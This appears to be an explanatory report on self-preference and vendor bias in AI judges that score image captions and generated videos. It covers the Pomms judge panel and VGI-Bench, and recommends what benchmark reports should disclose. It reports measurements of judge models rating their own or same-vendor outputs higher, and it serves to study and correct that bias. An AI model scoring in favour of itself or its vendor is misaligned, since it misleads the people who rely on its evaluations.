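Averaging judges' scores gives every judge the same weight, including less accurate or more biased ones. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) uses human ratings to choose and weight the judges in Pomms, a panel that scores image captions. Twelve vision-language models each captioned 4,500 images and then scored all the captions, producing about 1.3 million scores.

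To measure self-preference, Koyama and colleagues first put the judges' scores on the same scale by adjusting for each judge's leniency and spread. They then calculated how many standard deviations a judge's score for its own captions was above the average judge's score for those captions. A difference of zero means no self-preference.

Pomms adds judges one at a time, keeps those that improve the match with human ratings, and sets their weights with a simple regression on 26,382 human-rated captions. The table shows agreement as a rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, on two separate test sets.

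| Judge or panel | Self-preference | Agreement, Nebula | Agreement, Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B alone | 3.03 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| Both together | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| With Eagle2-9B added | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| With LLaVA-OneVision-7B added | −0.19 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| With DeepSeek-VL2 added | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| With Qwen2.5-VL-7B added | 0.52 | 57.0 | 59.6 |

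Koyama and colleagues prefer the five-model panel, which has a self-preference score of 0.15. It agrees with people slightly more than GPT-4o does on Nebula, the dataset that supplied the training ratings, but 2.5 points less on Flickr8k-Expert. The three-model panel shows more self-preference, but it agrees with people best on Flickr8k-Expert and costs less to run. Adding a judge doesn't always reduce self-preference; GPT-4o and InternVL together showed more of it than GPT-4o alone.

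The score of 0.15 probably understates the bias a little, because Koyama and colleagues chose this version for having the score closest to zero. It also masks errors in opposite directions. The panel underrated captions by LLaVA-OneVision by 0.90 standard deviations and overrated those by DeepSeek-VL2 by 0.67, although both models belong to the panel. Still, the preference for InternVL's captions fell from 3.03 with InternVL as judge to 0.34 with the panel, a much larger drop than any of these errors.

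A video version would need human ratings of generated clips and several model calls per clip. With only three judges there are few weights to estimate, so it could probably work with far fewer ratings than Pomms used. The builders would have to test the weights on generators whose clips weren't in the ratings, since a new generator may have faults that the judges detect less well.

### When the neutral judge is too weak

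Choosing a judge from a company with no generator in the test removes the vendor tie, but it helps only if that judge can score the videos well. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested pixel generators on visual reasoning tasks, such as driving a toy car through a maze from a given starting picture. The judge checks whether the video reaches the goal and whether it breaks any rules on the way. The paper compared four candidate judges with more than 1,100 human preferences between pairs of videos.

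The table lists each judge's AUC, which measures how well the difference between two videos' scores predicts which one people preferred. An AUC of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect prediction.

| Judge | Generator from the same vendor | AUC | Pairs judged as people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Veo 3.1 | 0.803 | 73.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Sora 2 | 0.690 | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Wan 2.2 and 2.7 | 0.624 | 59.1% |
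| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | None | 0.478 | 47.9% |

Claude Haiku, the only neutral judge, did no better than chance. Replacing Gemini with it would have removed any preference for Veo, but also nearly all the useful information in the scores.

The possible gain here is small. Gemini scored Veo 32.0 out of 100, which put it seventh of the nine generators in the main results. The eighth scored 21.6, so Veo would have stayed seventh even if ten of its points had come from same-vendor bias.

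A judge that is less accurate on individual pairs can be the better choice if its errors are random and the benchmark is large enough, because random errors average out over many videos while vendor bias does not. Assuming that score differences follow a normal distribution, GPT-5-mini would need roughly three times as many videos as Gemini to separate two generators equally well, and Qwen3.6-Plus about seven times as many. No number of videos would be enough for Claude Haiku, because its scores carry no detectable signal.

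The result doesn't mean that Claude judges in general are poor at video. He et al. compared four models in a similar price range, all using the main Gemini judge's procedure, which may suit Gemini best. In CodingVBench, the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed closely with people, although that task was much easier. A builder who wants a neutral judge should test several on a small set of human-rated clips before replacing a more accurate one.

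### What a benchmark report should disclose

Whichever remedy the builders choose, readers need enough information to check it. At a minimum, they need the judge's exact version, because preferences can differ between models from one vendor. They also need the judge's settings, which for video include the number of frames, their size and whether the judge received sound. Han and Kim ran GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off and can't tell whether its poor agreement with voters came from the model or from that setting.

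The most useful single item to report is the full table of average scores, with a row for each judge and a column for each system. It should include own-vendor scores even if the leaderboard leaves them out. Readers can use it to estimate leniency, calculate double differences and see how the ranking changes without a given judge. The table should also give the number of videos behind each average, since a judge may have refused some videos or scored only a subset.

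A second table should show which judges share a vendor with which systems, and which cells pair a model with itself. It should also include known ties through captioning, prompt rewriting or reward models. Results should then appear separately for each judge, because self-preference can differ between judges. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, all three judges came from vendors whose models it evaluated, but self-preference was concentrated in the Google judge.

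Every bias estimate needs an interval that treats all the judges' scores for one video as a single observation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, in text comparisons, 79% of test panels gave a statistically significant result when the analysis counted ten judges' votes on each pair as independent, but only 52% did when it counted each pair once. For video, resampling whole prompts, with all their videos and scores, avoids the same mistake. The report should also give the smallest bias the test could reliably have detected.

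The report should also name the people or models that wrote the prompts, the rubrics and any reference answers. When all the judges use the same questions, as in ReelCodeBench and WorldJen, their scores can't reveal an advantage that comes from the questions.
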